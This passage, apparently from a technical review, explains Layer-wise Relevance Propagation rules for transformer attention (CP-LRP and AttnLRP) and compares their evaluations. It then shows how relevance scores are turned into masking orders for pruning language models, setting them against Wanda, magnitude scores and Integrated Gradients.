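In practice the denominators also include the small stabiliser $\varepsilon$. Omitting the factor of 2 amounts to applying the epsilon rule separately to each term in the product, which would double the total relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021) had already pointed out that naive propagation through self-attention doesn't preserve the total. According to Achtibat and colleagues, that paper's method restored the total by rescaling the scores afterwards.

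In the two-token example, the values now get 0.731 and −0.134, half of what CP-LRP gave them. The attention weights get the same two amounts, so a total of 0.597 goes on to the softmax.

#### The softmax

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues also expand around the actual input. Raising an attention logit raises its own weight and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial Z_i} = \begin{cases} A_j(1 - A_j) & i = j \\ -A_j A_i & i \neq j \end{cases}$$

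This is for a single query, so $i$ and $j$ both stand for tokens it attends to. Multiplying each slope by $Z_i$ and by $R(A_j)/A_j$ gives the relevance that logit $i$ receives from weight $j$. From its own weight it receives $(1 - A_i)Z_i R(A_i)$, and from each of the others $-A_i Z_i R(A_j)$. Adding these up gives the softmax rule:

$$R(Z_i) = Z_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i \sum_j R(A_j)\Big)$$

The bracket compares the relevance of a token's attention weight with the share it would get if the softmax's total relevance were divided according to attention alone. A token whose value contributes more than its weight would suggest has a positive bracket. In the example, the first logit gets

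$$1 \times (0.731 - 0.731 \times 0.597) = 0.295$$

The second logit is zero, so it receives no relevance. The softmax receives 0.597 and passes 0.295 to the logits, and the hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.302.

#### Queries and keys

An attention logit is again a sum of products, $Q_{ir}K_{jr}/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the equal split applies a second time:

$$R(Q_{ir}) = \sum_j \frac{Q_{ir}K_{jr}}{2\sqrt{d_k}\,Z_{ij}}R(Z_{ij}), \qquad R(K_{jr}) = \sum_i \frac{Q_{ir}K_{jr}}{2\sqrt{d_k}\,Z_{ij}}R(Z_{ij})$$

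The query and the first key each receive half of 0.295, or about 0.147. The epsilon rule then propagates the relevance of the queries, keys and values back through their weight matrices to the layer's input, where the three contributions are summed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence but argues that both the equal split and the softmax rule can make the scores diverge from leave-one-out effects.

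#### Both variants as modified gradients

Either variant needs only small changes to the forward code, as the feed-forward rules do. The square brackets again mark what the backward pass treats as constant:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the values | $[A]\,V$ | $\tfrac12 AV + [\tfrac12 AV]$ |
| Softmax | No relevance arrives | Unchanged |
| Comparing queries and keys | No relevance arrives | $\tfrac12 QK^\top + [\tfrac12 QK^\top]$ |

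Arras and colleagues proved that the softmax rule is identical to Gradient×Input, so the softmax needs no change. AttnLRP's scores within a single head are therefore rescaled gradient scores. The values get half of what Gradient×Input would give them, and the queries and keys get a quarter because their relevance has been split equally twice. In the example, a quarter of 0.590 is the 0.147 found above.

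### What the hidden bias absorbs

Achtibat and colleagues justify the hidden bias by noting that a softmax whose inputs are all zero still returns equal weights of $1/N$ for $N$ tokens, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. In the example, equal weights would give an output of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Only half of the output's relevance goes to the attention weights, so this accounts for 0.25 of the 0.302 that the bias absorbs. The other 0.052 is the error from approximating the softmax with a straight line.

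Earlier methods didn't let the bias keep this relevance. Some passed each weight's relevance straight to its logit, and another shared out the bias equally among the logits. Both approaches can give relevance to a logit of zero, which causes the same instability as sharing out the bias of a linear layer. Achtibat and colleagues show this effect in Llama 2-7B, using a question about Mount Everest. With either earlier approach, the relevances ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

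AttnLRP therefore conserves relevance only if the hidden bias is counted. In the example, the values receive 0.597 and the query and key together receive 0.295, for a total of 0.892. Adding the bias's 0.302 brings the total back to 1.193, apart from rounding. Achtibat and colleagues include the bias and consider the relevance preserved. Arras and colleagues agree on the arithmetic but leave the bias out, so they say that the softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance between the layer's outputs and its inputs.

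The difference matters for the bug test that sets every bias in the model to zero. The test works for CP-LRP. With AttnLRP, a mismatch at the input doesn't necessarily mean the code has a mistake, because the softmax's hidden bias isn't a parameter and can't be set to zero.

The bias can also receive relevance of the opposite sign, which leaves the logits with more than reached the softmax. Swapping the two values in the example changes the output to −0.193, of which −0.097 goes to the softmax. The logits then receive −0.295, about three times as much, and the bias receives +0.198. When nearly all the attention falls on one token, the slopes of the softmax are close to zero and the bias absorbs almost all the relevance sent to the softmax, but the other half still passes through the values.

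### What each variant can score

Masking the query in the two-token head by setting it to zero makes both attention logits zero, so the output falls to 0.5, an effect of 0.693.

| Part masked | Effect on the head's output | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0.731 |
| Second value | −0.269 | −0.269 | −0.134 |
| Query | 0.693 | 0 | 0.147 |
| First key | 0.693 | 0 | 0.147 |

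CP-LRP's scores for the values exactly match the effects of masking them, because the output is linear in the values. It gives the query and key scores of zero, although masking either one removes more than half of the output. AttnLRP gives a nonzero score to every part that matters, and here it also ranks them correctly, but its scores are all smaller than the effects of masking, at half the effect for the values and about a fifth for the query.

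This makes CP-LRP unsuitable for ranking the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which all score zero regardless of what they do. In LLaMA-3.1-8B these matrices have 5,120 rows per block, about 12% of the rows that Eswar and colleagues count. In gated feed-forward layers, Achtibat and colleagues pair CP-LRP with the older rule that treats the gate as constant, so the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$, another third of the total, also score zero. A selector built on this version could not rank 45% of the model's rows.

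The gap also affects components in earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe pairs of heads that help small models continue repeated text. At each token, the first head writes information about the token before it into the residual stream, and the second head uses that information in its keys to find what followed the current token last time. CP-LRP passes no relevance back through the second head's keys, so the first head receives none for providing this information. It can still receive relevance through other paths, such as the second head's values or the residual stream.

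For a whole head, however, both variants start from the relevance of its output, which is 1.193 in the example. If that relevance is the same in both, the choice of attention rule doesn't change the head's own score, only how the score divides inside the head and what passes to earlier layers. In a model with many layers, the two variants can still rank early heads differently, because the relevance that reaches an early head's output has already passed through later attention layers.

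### The original tests of AttnLRP

When Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, they compared it with CP-LRP and other methods by how well each scored the tokens of a prompt. For next-word prediction, they ran Llama 2-7B on 4,000 Wikipedia samples with 512-token contexts. They summed each token's relevance and set whole token embeddings to zero. The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for CP-LRP.

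On the same test, Integrated Gradients scored 4.05 and plain Gradient×Input scored 0.18, barely above the −0.07 of a random ranking. A method that combines attention maps across layers, weighted by their gradients, came second with 9.79, ahead of CP-LRP, but it can't score components outside the attention maps.

A second test, which didn't remove anything, used SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with the answers marked in the text. Achtibat and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% of the time with CP-LRP. The test assumes that the model relies only on the marked words, which Achtibat and colleagues concede isn't entirely accurate.

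Much of the advantage comes from outside attention. Mixtral and Llama 2 both have gated feed-forward layers. Mixtral also has a routing step, which picks a few of several feed-forward networks for each token and weights their outputs with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP everywhere and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

| Rules | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD |
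|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also at the gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in the routing | – | – | 0.96 |

The first two columns show the area between the curves, and the last shows accuracy. The attention rules account for slightly more than half of the improvement on Wikipedia and slightly less than half on the other two. Achtibat and colleagues count standard attention as the only source of difficulty in Flan-T5-XL, where AttnLRP scored 0.94 and CP-LRP scored 0.91. The gap is also small in vision transformers when both methods use the gamma rule, with scores of 6.19 and 6.06 on the model they tested most. For such models, they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, if speed matters.

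None of these numbers measures the effect of masking a component. Removing a token tests whether relevance, after passing back through every layer, lands on the right input tokens. A method could do well on this test and still divide relevance badly within a layer, for example between the queries and the values.

In a small demonstration with Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues switched off the neuron associated with cold places and strongly amplified another associated with sweets. The model then continued the ice bear prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that AttnLRP can find neurons with a recognisable effect. But they made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from switching off the first neuron.

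### The 2025 comparison

Arras and colleagues compared the two variants again in 2025 and found that the better one depends on the model. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". As before, they computed relevance for the difference between the two verb forms' logits. A model that picks the right form should be relying on the subject, so the subject should have the most relevance.

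The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, a related method, also holds the attention weights fixed but doesn't trace relevance back through feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which has a different layout.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.080 |
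| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP performs best on Llama by a clear margin and on BERT by a smaller one. On GPT-2 it ranks last of the three methods, behind the two that hold the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP also scores higher than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but lower on GPT-2, on two other measures, one based on the subject's rank and the other on its share of the positive relevance.

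Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar parts. Gated feed-forward layers may account for some of AttnLRP's lead on Llama, because the two variants use different rules for products in general, and neither BERT nor GPT-2 has such layers. But neither gates nor the choice of output explains the difference between BERT and GPT-2. According to LXT's documentation, AttnLRP works best on GPT-2 with contrastive explanations, which Arras and colleagues used.

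The reversal is a reason to test both variants on the model being masked instead of assuming that the newer one is better. Arras and colleagues suggest that the relevances of hidden layers could be useful for pruning, but they evaluated only the scores of input tokens, for which the grammar of the sentence determines the correct answer.

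## How relevance scores become a masking order

One backward pass leaves a relevance score on every unit at every token of a single text. A masking order needs one number per component, which leaves several choices to make. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
total[c] = 0 for every component c
for each text in the reference set:
    run the model forward and store the activations
    compute the target: a logit, a loss or a difference of logits
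    run one backward pass from the target
    for each component c:
        total[c] += relevance of c, summed over tokens
score[c] = total[c] / number of texts
if ranking by size: score[c] = |score[c]|
for each group (a row, a layer or the whole model):
    sort its components by score, lowest first
    set the first q of them to zero
```

This masks in LeRF order. Sorting highest first gives MoRF.

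### Scoring neurons, weights, rows and heads

A neuron's score is its relevance. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* example shows how to compute relevance inside a Llama model. A hook stores each block's output during the forward pass, and after the backward pass the program multiplies that output by its modified gradient. The example sums the products across the dimensions of the residual stream to get one value per token for a heatmap. To rank neurons, one hooks the neurons instead and sums each neuron's products across tokens.

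Scores for single weights came later than scores for units. Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, needed them for quantization, which stores each weight with only a few bits and rounds many weights to zero. Under the basic rule, output $j$ passes a certain amount of relevance to input $i$. All of it travels along one connection, so they assign it to that connection's weight:

$$R(W_{ji}) = \frac{x_i\, W_{ji}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

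Because the activation and the weight play the same role in this formula, a weight's relevance is the weight times its modified gradient, just as a unit's relevance is its activation times its modified gradient. The scores of all connections leaving an input add up to the input's relevance, and the scores of those entering an output add up to the output's relevance minus the share that the bias absorbs.

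Becking and colleagues worked with image and audio networks, where a convolutional filter applies the same weight at many places. They add up the relevance from all of them. A language model applies each weight once per token, so the sum runs over tokens:

$$R(W_{ji}) = \sum_t \frac{x_{ti}\, W_{ji}}{z_{tj}}\, R_{tj}$$

PyTorch already adds up a weight's gradient over all its uses, so this takes no extra code, but it does take memory to hold a gradient for every weight. LXT's example switches these gradients off, which is fine for scoring neurons but not for scoring weights.

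A row's score is the relevance of the output it computes. In the small network from the section on feed-forward layers, the two weights into $h_1$ score 6 and −3, which add up to $h_1$'s relevance of 3. If the row has a bias, the row's score includes the bias's share of the relevance. This suits Eswar and colleagues' method, because they zero the bias along with the weights when they mask a row.

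In a gated feed-forward layer, each neuron corresponds to a row of $W_{\text{up}}$, the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, and a column of $W_{\text{down}}$. A row of $W_{\text{down}}$ combines the outputs of all the neurons and adds the result to one dimension of the residual stream, so rows and neurons are not interchangeable.

*Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) scores an attention head by adding up the relevance of its attention weights over all query and key positions. This earlier paper from the group behind the 2025 work on language models deals with image classifiers. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance of a head's output to the attention weights, so the head's score is half of its output's relevance, apart from the stabiliser. The factor of two makes no difference when ranking heads against each other, but it would when ranking heads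 against neurons. CP-LRP sends no relevance to the attention weights, so with that variant one has to score the head's output directly.

### Adding up over tokens and texts

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues sum a neuron's relevance over tokens, and both they and Hatefi and colleagues average over the reference set:

$$\bar R_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t R_{c,t}(\text{text}_n)$$

Dividing by $N$ doesn't affect the ranking, but the relative weight of each text does. When the target is a single logit, conservation makes the total relevance in a layer equal to that logit, however long the text is. A text with a target logit of 20 therefore counts about twice as much as one with a logit of 10. Becking and colleagues consider this sensible because a low output usually means the prediction is unconfident, and they think its relevances should then count less. But when they compared each weight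 with its relevance, they started every backward pass from 1 so that all samples counted equally.

The value passed to the backward call can change this weighting. LXT's example passes the logit's value, and PyTorch multiplies every gradient by it, so the products of activation and gradient sum to the square of the logit. This doesn't matter in that example, because the program rescales each layer's scores to lie between −1 and 1. In an average over texts, however, a text with a logit of 20 would count four times as much as a text with a logit of 10. LXT also has a variant in which, according to its documentation, relevance scores replace the gradients, and for that variant the logit's value is the right one to pass.

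Signed scores can also cancel. A neuron with a relevance of 4 on one text and −4 on another averages zero, the same as a neuron that never does anything. Taking the absolute value of that average still gives zero, whereas averaging the absolute values would give 4. Becking and colleagues take absolute values after summing over a batch, so scores within the batch can still cancel. For attention heads, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues describe a compromise that sums over the keys, takes the absolute value at each query position, and then sums over queries and images. Only contributions from different keys at the same query position can still cancel.

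Whether cancellation is a flaw depends on the goal. If masking a component helps on one text and hurts equally on another, average performance stays the same, and a score near zero correctly predicts this. But someone who wants the model's answers to stay the same on every text would not want to mask that component. The number of texts also matters, as a later section explains.

### Choosing what to explain

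The simplest starting point for relevance propagation is a single logit. LXT uses the highest logit at the last position of the prompt, so each backward pass explains one prediction. Hatefi and colleagues say their method starts from a chosen output, but they don't specify which logit they use in their compression experiments.

Eswar and colleagues instead start from the next-token loss (the logarithm of the perplexity), so one pass covers every position. Their 128 reference texts have up to 128 tokens each, which gives up to about 16,000 predictions, compared with 128 if they used one logit per text.

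A loss also weights predictions differently from a logit. Let $p_k$ be the probability of token $k$ and $z_k$ its logit. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct token and $p_k$ for every other token. With the modified gradient, each logit therefore starts with a relevance of

$$R(z_k) = z_k\,(p_k - [k \text{ is correct}])$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. Take a vocabulary of two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, where the first token is correct and has a probability of 0.88. It starts with a relevance of $2 \times (-0.12) = -0.24$. If its logit rises to 6, its probability becomes 0.9975 and its starting relevance shrinks to about −0.015. A confident correct prediction hardly counts, whereas with the logit as the target it would count three times as much as before.

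A component that helps the model lowers the loss, so it gets negative relevance. Masking components from the lowest score to the highest would therefore remove the most helpful ones first. To avoid this, one has to flip the signs or use absolute values before sorting.

A difference between two logits suits questions about a choice between two tokens, such as the singular and plural verbs that Arras and colleagues used. Eswar and colleagues use a similar target to study refusals, comparing the logits of tokens that open a refusal, such as the start of "Unfortunately", with those of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They define this margin in their text with the highest logit in each set, but their algorithm uses the average, which makes the backward pass start from every token in each set instead of just one.

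A component that raises every logit by the same amount gets no relevance when the target is a loss, because the slopes above sum to zero over the vocabulary. The same is true when the target is a logit difference. If the target is a single logit, that component could look important even though it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

### Signed or absolute scores

Hatefi and colleagues give a general formula that sorts the raw scores and masks the lowest, but in their compression experiments they rank weights by the magnitude of their scores. Both methods put components with positive relevance in the same order, but they put those with negative relevance in opposite orders. Ranking by raw score masks the components that most strongly oppose the target before any that have no effect. If components are ranked by magnitude, those with scores near zero are masked first, and those that strongly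 oppose the target are kept along with those that strongly support it.

The small network has six weights. Its inputs are 2 and 1, and its output $y$ is 1. Zeroing one weight at a time gives these effects:

| Connection | Weight | Relevance | $y$ without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 1 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | −1 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| $x_1 \to h_2$ | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
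| $x_2 \to h_2$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| $h_1 \to y$ | 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| $h_2 \to y$ | −1 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Five of the six scores match the effects exactly. The exception is the connection from $x_1$ to $h_1$, which scores 6 but changes the output by only 3. The ReLU limits the drop, just as it does when one removes $x_1$ itself.

The two masking orders, written as the scores of the weights they mask, are:

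- Signed: −3, −2, −1, −1, 3, 6
- Absolute: −1, −1, −2, then −3 and 3 in either order, then 6

Both orders correctly sort weights by the quantity they use, with one exception. The signed order runs from the weights whose removal raises $y$ most to those whose removal lowers it most. The absolute order runs from the smallest changes in $y$ to the largest, except that it separates the 6 from the two 3s even though removing any of these three weights has an effect of the same size.

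Masking the first two weights in the signed order removes the connections from $x_2$ to $h_1$ and from $h_2$ to $y$, which raises $y$ from 1 to 6. Masking the first two in the absolute order removes both connections into $h_2$, which raises $y$ only to 3.

Becking and colleagues give two reasons to keep components with negative relevance, even though $y = 6$ might look like an improvement if $y$ were the logit of the correct answer. These components may support outputs that are correct for other inputs, and they may help keep activations balanced across the network. In a language model, a neuron that lowers the logit for "Arctic" may be needed when the answer is "desert".

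Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compared absolute and signed rankings on image classifiers, and the best setting for every network they tried used absolute ranking. The choice of ranking could matter more than the propagation rules. For the attention heads of a vision transformer, changing the ranking shifted performance by 0.061, while changing the rule in any one group of layers shifted it by at most 0.048. Signed scores are still useful when the aim is to change an output, for example to remove an unwanted behaviour.

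Some propagation rules take the decision out of the user's hands. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $c_{ji} = W_{ji}x_i$, and with $c^+$ and $c^-$ for its positive and negative parts, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{c_{ji}^+}{\sum_k c_{jk}^+} - \beta\,\frac{c_{ji}^-}{\sum_k c_{jk}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

For contributions of 8 and −3 and a relevance of 5, setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ gives scores of 10 and −5, while setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives 5 and 0. Yeom and colleagues used the second, positive-only version, also known as the z-plus rule, for pruning. With this rule, no score can be negative if the target is positive, so ranking by signed or absolute scores gives the same order. But Becking and colleagues point out that parts of the network that contribute only negatively may get no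 relevance and would then be among the first pruned, so they used $\beta = 1$ for convolutional layers.

### Comparing within a row, a layer or the whole model

To mask half of a model's weights, one can take the lowest-scoring half of every row, of every layer, or of the whole model. In the small network, a row-wise ranking by absolute score has to mask one of the two weights into $h_1$, so it removes the one that scores −3. It also removes one of the weights into $h_2$ and the output weight that scores −2, and the output rises from 1 to 6. A global ranking also masks three weights, but it removes both weights into $h_2$ and the weight from $h_2$ to the output, so the output rises only to 3. A layer-wise ranking picks the same three weights as the global one.

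Row-wise ranking wastes some of its budget in this example because the rows aren't equally important. Its advantage is that it never compares scores from different parts of the model, which may be on different scales.

Relevance scores differ between layers partly because relevance is conserved. Each layer's relevance sums to roughly the same total, so components in a narrow layer tend to have higher scores than those in a wide one. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues saw this in a vision transformer, where the second linear layer of each feed-forward block generally had higher relevances than the first. They expected this because the second layer has a quarter as many neurons. A global ranking will therefore tend to mask more of a wide layer than of a narrow one. This may well be correct, since each neuron in a wide layer may do less.

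The constant factors that some propagation rules introduce are harder to justify. The half rule assigns half of a neuron's relevance to its row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and half to its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, although masking either row silences the whole neuron. The ranking within each matrix is unaffected because all its rows have the same factor. In a global ranking, however, these rows look less important than they are relative to rows of other matrices.

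A global ranking also counts the same relevance more than once. The two weights into $h_2$ score −1 each and the weight out of $h_2$ scores −2, but all three scores measure the same contribution. Masking all three weights changes the output by 2, although their scores add up to −4.

Eswar and colleagues pool all the rows they score into one global ranking. For compression, Hatefi and colleagues rank weights within each row, following the creators of Wanda, who found layer-wise and global ranking worse. They acknowledge that row-wise ranking may not be the best choice. They also try global ranking to isolate the parts behind one task. Fully sorting every weight in a model takes a lot of computation, so they divide the scores into partitions instead, and the share of weights they mask can differ slightly from the intended value.

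### Zeroing a component or replacing it with its mean

Hatefi et al. and Eswar et al. both set masked components to zero. An alternative is to replace a component's output with its average over the reference set, which removes the information that varies from text to text but keeps the constant part. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, replacing it with 5 changes almost nothing, but zeroing it removes about 5 times the neuron's outgoing vector at every token, and the rest of the model may depend on that contribution.

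Relevance is a better guide to zeroing than to mean replacement, since it measures a unit's whole contribution, starting from zero. Suppose $h_2$ in the small network averages 1.5 over the reference set. Its value on this input is 2 and its relevance is −2. Zeroing it raises $y$ from 1 to 3, as its relevance predicts, but replacing it with 1.5 raises $y$ only to 1.5. The matching score for mean replacement multiplies the gradient by the difference from the mean instead of the full activation:

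$$(h_2 - \bar h_2)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_2} = (2 - 1.5) \times (-1) = -0.5$$

A neuron with a large but constant activation can therefore have high relevance and still be safe to replace with its mean.

Mean replacement for a row only requires setting its weights to zero and its bias to the row's average output. Llama's linear layers have no biases, so one would have to add them. For single weights, zero is the natural choice, because compression saves memory and computation by not storing or multiplying the zeros.

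Replacing activations with their mean usually keeps them closer to the values they took during training than zeroing them does. A mask that works with one method may not work as well with the other.

### How the other selectors compute their scores

Most of LRP's competitors use the same ingredients but leave out the link to the output. The formulas for rows are those of Eswar and colleagues, except in the case of LRP, where the row's score is the relevance of its output:

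| Selector | Score of one weight | Score of row $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert W_{ji}\rvert$ | Mean of $\lvert W_{ji}\rvert$ over $i$ |
| Mean activation | – | Mean of $\lvert z_j\rvert$ over texts and tokens |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ji}\rvert \cdot \lVert x_i\rVert_2$ | $\sum_i \lvert W_{ji}\rvert \cdot \mathrm{RMS}(x_i)$ |
| LRP | $\sum_t x_{ti}W_{ji}R_{tj}/z_{tj}$ | $\sum_t R_{tj}$ |

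Here $\lVert x_i\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $i$'s squared values over the reference set, and RMS is the root mean square of the same values.

For the six weights of the small network, with its one input as the reference set, the scores are:

| Connection | Magnitude | Wanda | LRP, absolute | Size of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1$ | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| $x_2 \to h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
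| $x_1 \to h_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 \to h_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1 \to y$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $h_2 \to y$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wanda gives the connection from $x_2$ to $h_1$ the same score as each of the two connections into $h_2$, although removing it changes the output three times as much. This is because Wanda measures how much a connection adds to the next unit, but doesn't account for the output multiplying $h_1$ by 3. Mean activation scores the hidden units $h_1$ at 1 and $h_2$ at 2, so it would put $h_1$ first in the masking order, even though $h_1$ has the larger effect on the output.

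Becking and colleagues found the same weakness in using magnitude as a score in a network that recognises spoken commands. Many large weights had little relevance, and some small and medium ones had a lot, especially near the input. This comparison doesn't test either score against the effect of masking, so it shows only that the two methods would choose different weights.

Wanda and LRP give the same ranking within each row of the table, where a row holds the weights into one unit. For a single token, LRP's score is the contribution $x_iW_{ji}$ multiplied by $R_j/z_j$, which is the same for every weight in the row, so ranking the row by absolute relevance gives Wanda's order. With many tokens, this factor varies from one token to the next and the orders can differ, but a row-wise comparison still ignores much of what LRP adds, namely how much the output of each row matters.

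This may help explain why Hatefi and colleagues got the best results from Wanda with row-wise ranking, but from LRP and plain gradients with global ranking. They were searching a small language model for the weights used in a grammatical task.

Hatefi and colleagues also argue that Wanda can't score attention heads because it works on individual weights and activations. That is true of its original formula, but Eswar and colleagues get a score for each row by summing over its weights, and one could extend the sum to all the rows of a head. The total still wouldn't measure whether the head's output affects the prediction.

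Wanda's main advantage is that it runs faster and uses less memory. On TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, Hatefi and colleagues needed about 5 seconds and 60 GB of memory to compute relevances for one text of 2,048 tokens. Wanda took about 1 second and 5 GB.

Integrated Gradients does depend on the output. For an input $x_i$ and a baseline $x'_i$, its score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

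Eswar and colleagues start their 16 steps from a baseline of zero, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use 20 steps.

Averaging gradients over a path can capture a non-linearity that a single gradient misses. Suppose the weight connecting $x_1$ to $h_1$ gradually increases from 0 to its actual value of 1. The output doesn't change during the first half of the increase, because the ReLU is off, and then rises with a slope of 6 during the second half. The average slope is 3, which equals the leave-one-out effect that LRP overestimated.

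But this requires a separate path for each weight, which would take more computation than removing each weight in turn. A selector has to move everything along one shared path. If both inputs scale up from zero together, neither ReLU in the small network switches, because the network has no biases. The slopes stay constant, and Integrated Gradients gives the inputs scores of 5 and −4, as LRP does.

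Eswar and colleagues also combine LRP and Integrated Gradients by ranking all rows with each method and averaging the two ranks. They hope the methods make different mistakes. Averaging ranks also avoids the need to put the two methods' scores on a common scale.

### Tuning the propagation rules for pruning

Researchers designed most LRP rules to produce clear heatmaps, and the same rules may not give the best masking order. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues therefore optimise the choice of rules. They divide an image classifier into four parts: the first quarter of the hidden layers, the middle half, the last quarter, and the final classification layers. Each part can have its own rule, such as epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta or z-plus. For vision transformers they also vary the softmax rule, and for all networks they try ranking by signed and by absolute relevance.

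To evaluate a combination, they mask the network at 20 rates from 0% to 95% and average the accuracy, which gives the area under the curve of accuracy against masking rate. They first use Bayesian optimisation, which picks promising combinations based on earlier results, and then test every combination in the reduced space that remains.

The networks were trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. On this full task, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a few percent of the components of two convolutional networks before accuracy fell, compared with about 20% for a vision transformer. They ran the main comparison on a simpler task with three classes, where much more of each network can be removed and the differences between methods are easier to see. They used ten reference images per class and repeated the test with 20 random seeds.

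The table shows the areas. "Heatmap rules" are combinations that earlier work had recommended for explaining inputs.

| Network and components | Tuned LRP | Heatmap rules | Rules of Yeom and colleagues | IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, filters | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
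| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On ResNet-18, tuned LRP could remove 41% of the filters while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, compared with 18% for the rules of Yeom and colleagues and 5% for random removal. For the transformer's heads, both those rules and Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random removal, so an unsuitable rule can remove the whole benefit of using relevance.

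For three of the four convolutional networks, the best combination the search found was a simple one, the epsilon rule in every layer with absolute ranking. On the transformer, the epsilon rule alone reached 0.83 for neurons and 0.85 for heads, so tuning added 0.04 for neurons and almost nothing for heads. These gains may be slightly too high, because the search optimized accuracy on ImageNet's validation images and could have overfit to them.

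Propagation rules that produced good heatmaps weren't always good for choosing what to mask. On the transformer, the heatmap rules did much worse at pruning than the tuned rules, which gave noisier and less faithful heatmaps. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the epsilon rule can be noisy at the input yet reliable inside the network because relevance has passed through fewer layers there. Adding up a component's relevance over many positions also averages out some of the noise.

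The choice of softmax rule made little difference. The best setting for neurons used CP-LRP and the best one for heads used AttnLRP's rule, but switching rules changed performance by only 0.006 for neurons and 0.012 for heads. It is unclear whether this holds for language models, because AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP on input tokens was larger in some of them than in vision transformers. When Hatefi and colleagues turned to language models in 2025, they used AttnLRP with the epsilon rule, which they chose for its numerical stability rather than through a similar search.

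## What happens when the least relevant parts are masked

LRP can be used to mask half of a language model's weights with a modest increase in perplexity. But using it to mask 30% of whole rows, rather than individual weights, leaves models barely able to predict text. These results come from different studies. This section starts with an older study of attention heads, then mostly compares the two results.

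### Attention heads in translation models

Voita and colleagues studied translation models in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The encoder has six layers of eight heads, 48 in total. To score a head, they summed the relevance of its output to the predicted token's logit, divided by the total for all heads in the layer, and averaged over the generation steps in a set of sentences. Their version of LRP is older than the attention rules described above and divides a product's relevance in proportion to the factors' values. If the factors are 2 and 3 and the relevance is 6, the factors receive 2.4 and 3.6.

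In each layer, a few heads were far more relevant than the others, and many of these had a recognisable function. Some gave their largest attention weight to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In every model, the most relevant head in the first layer attended to rare words.

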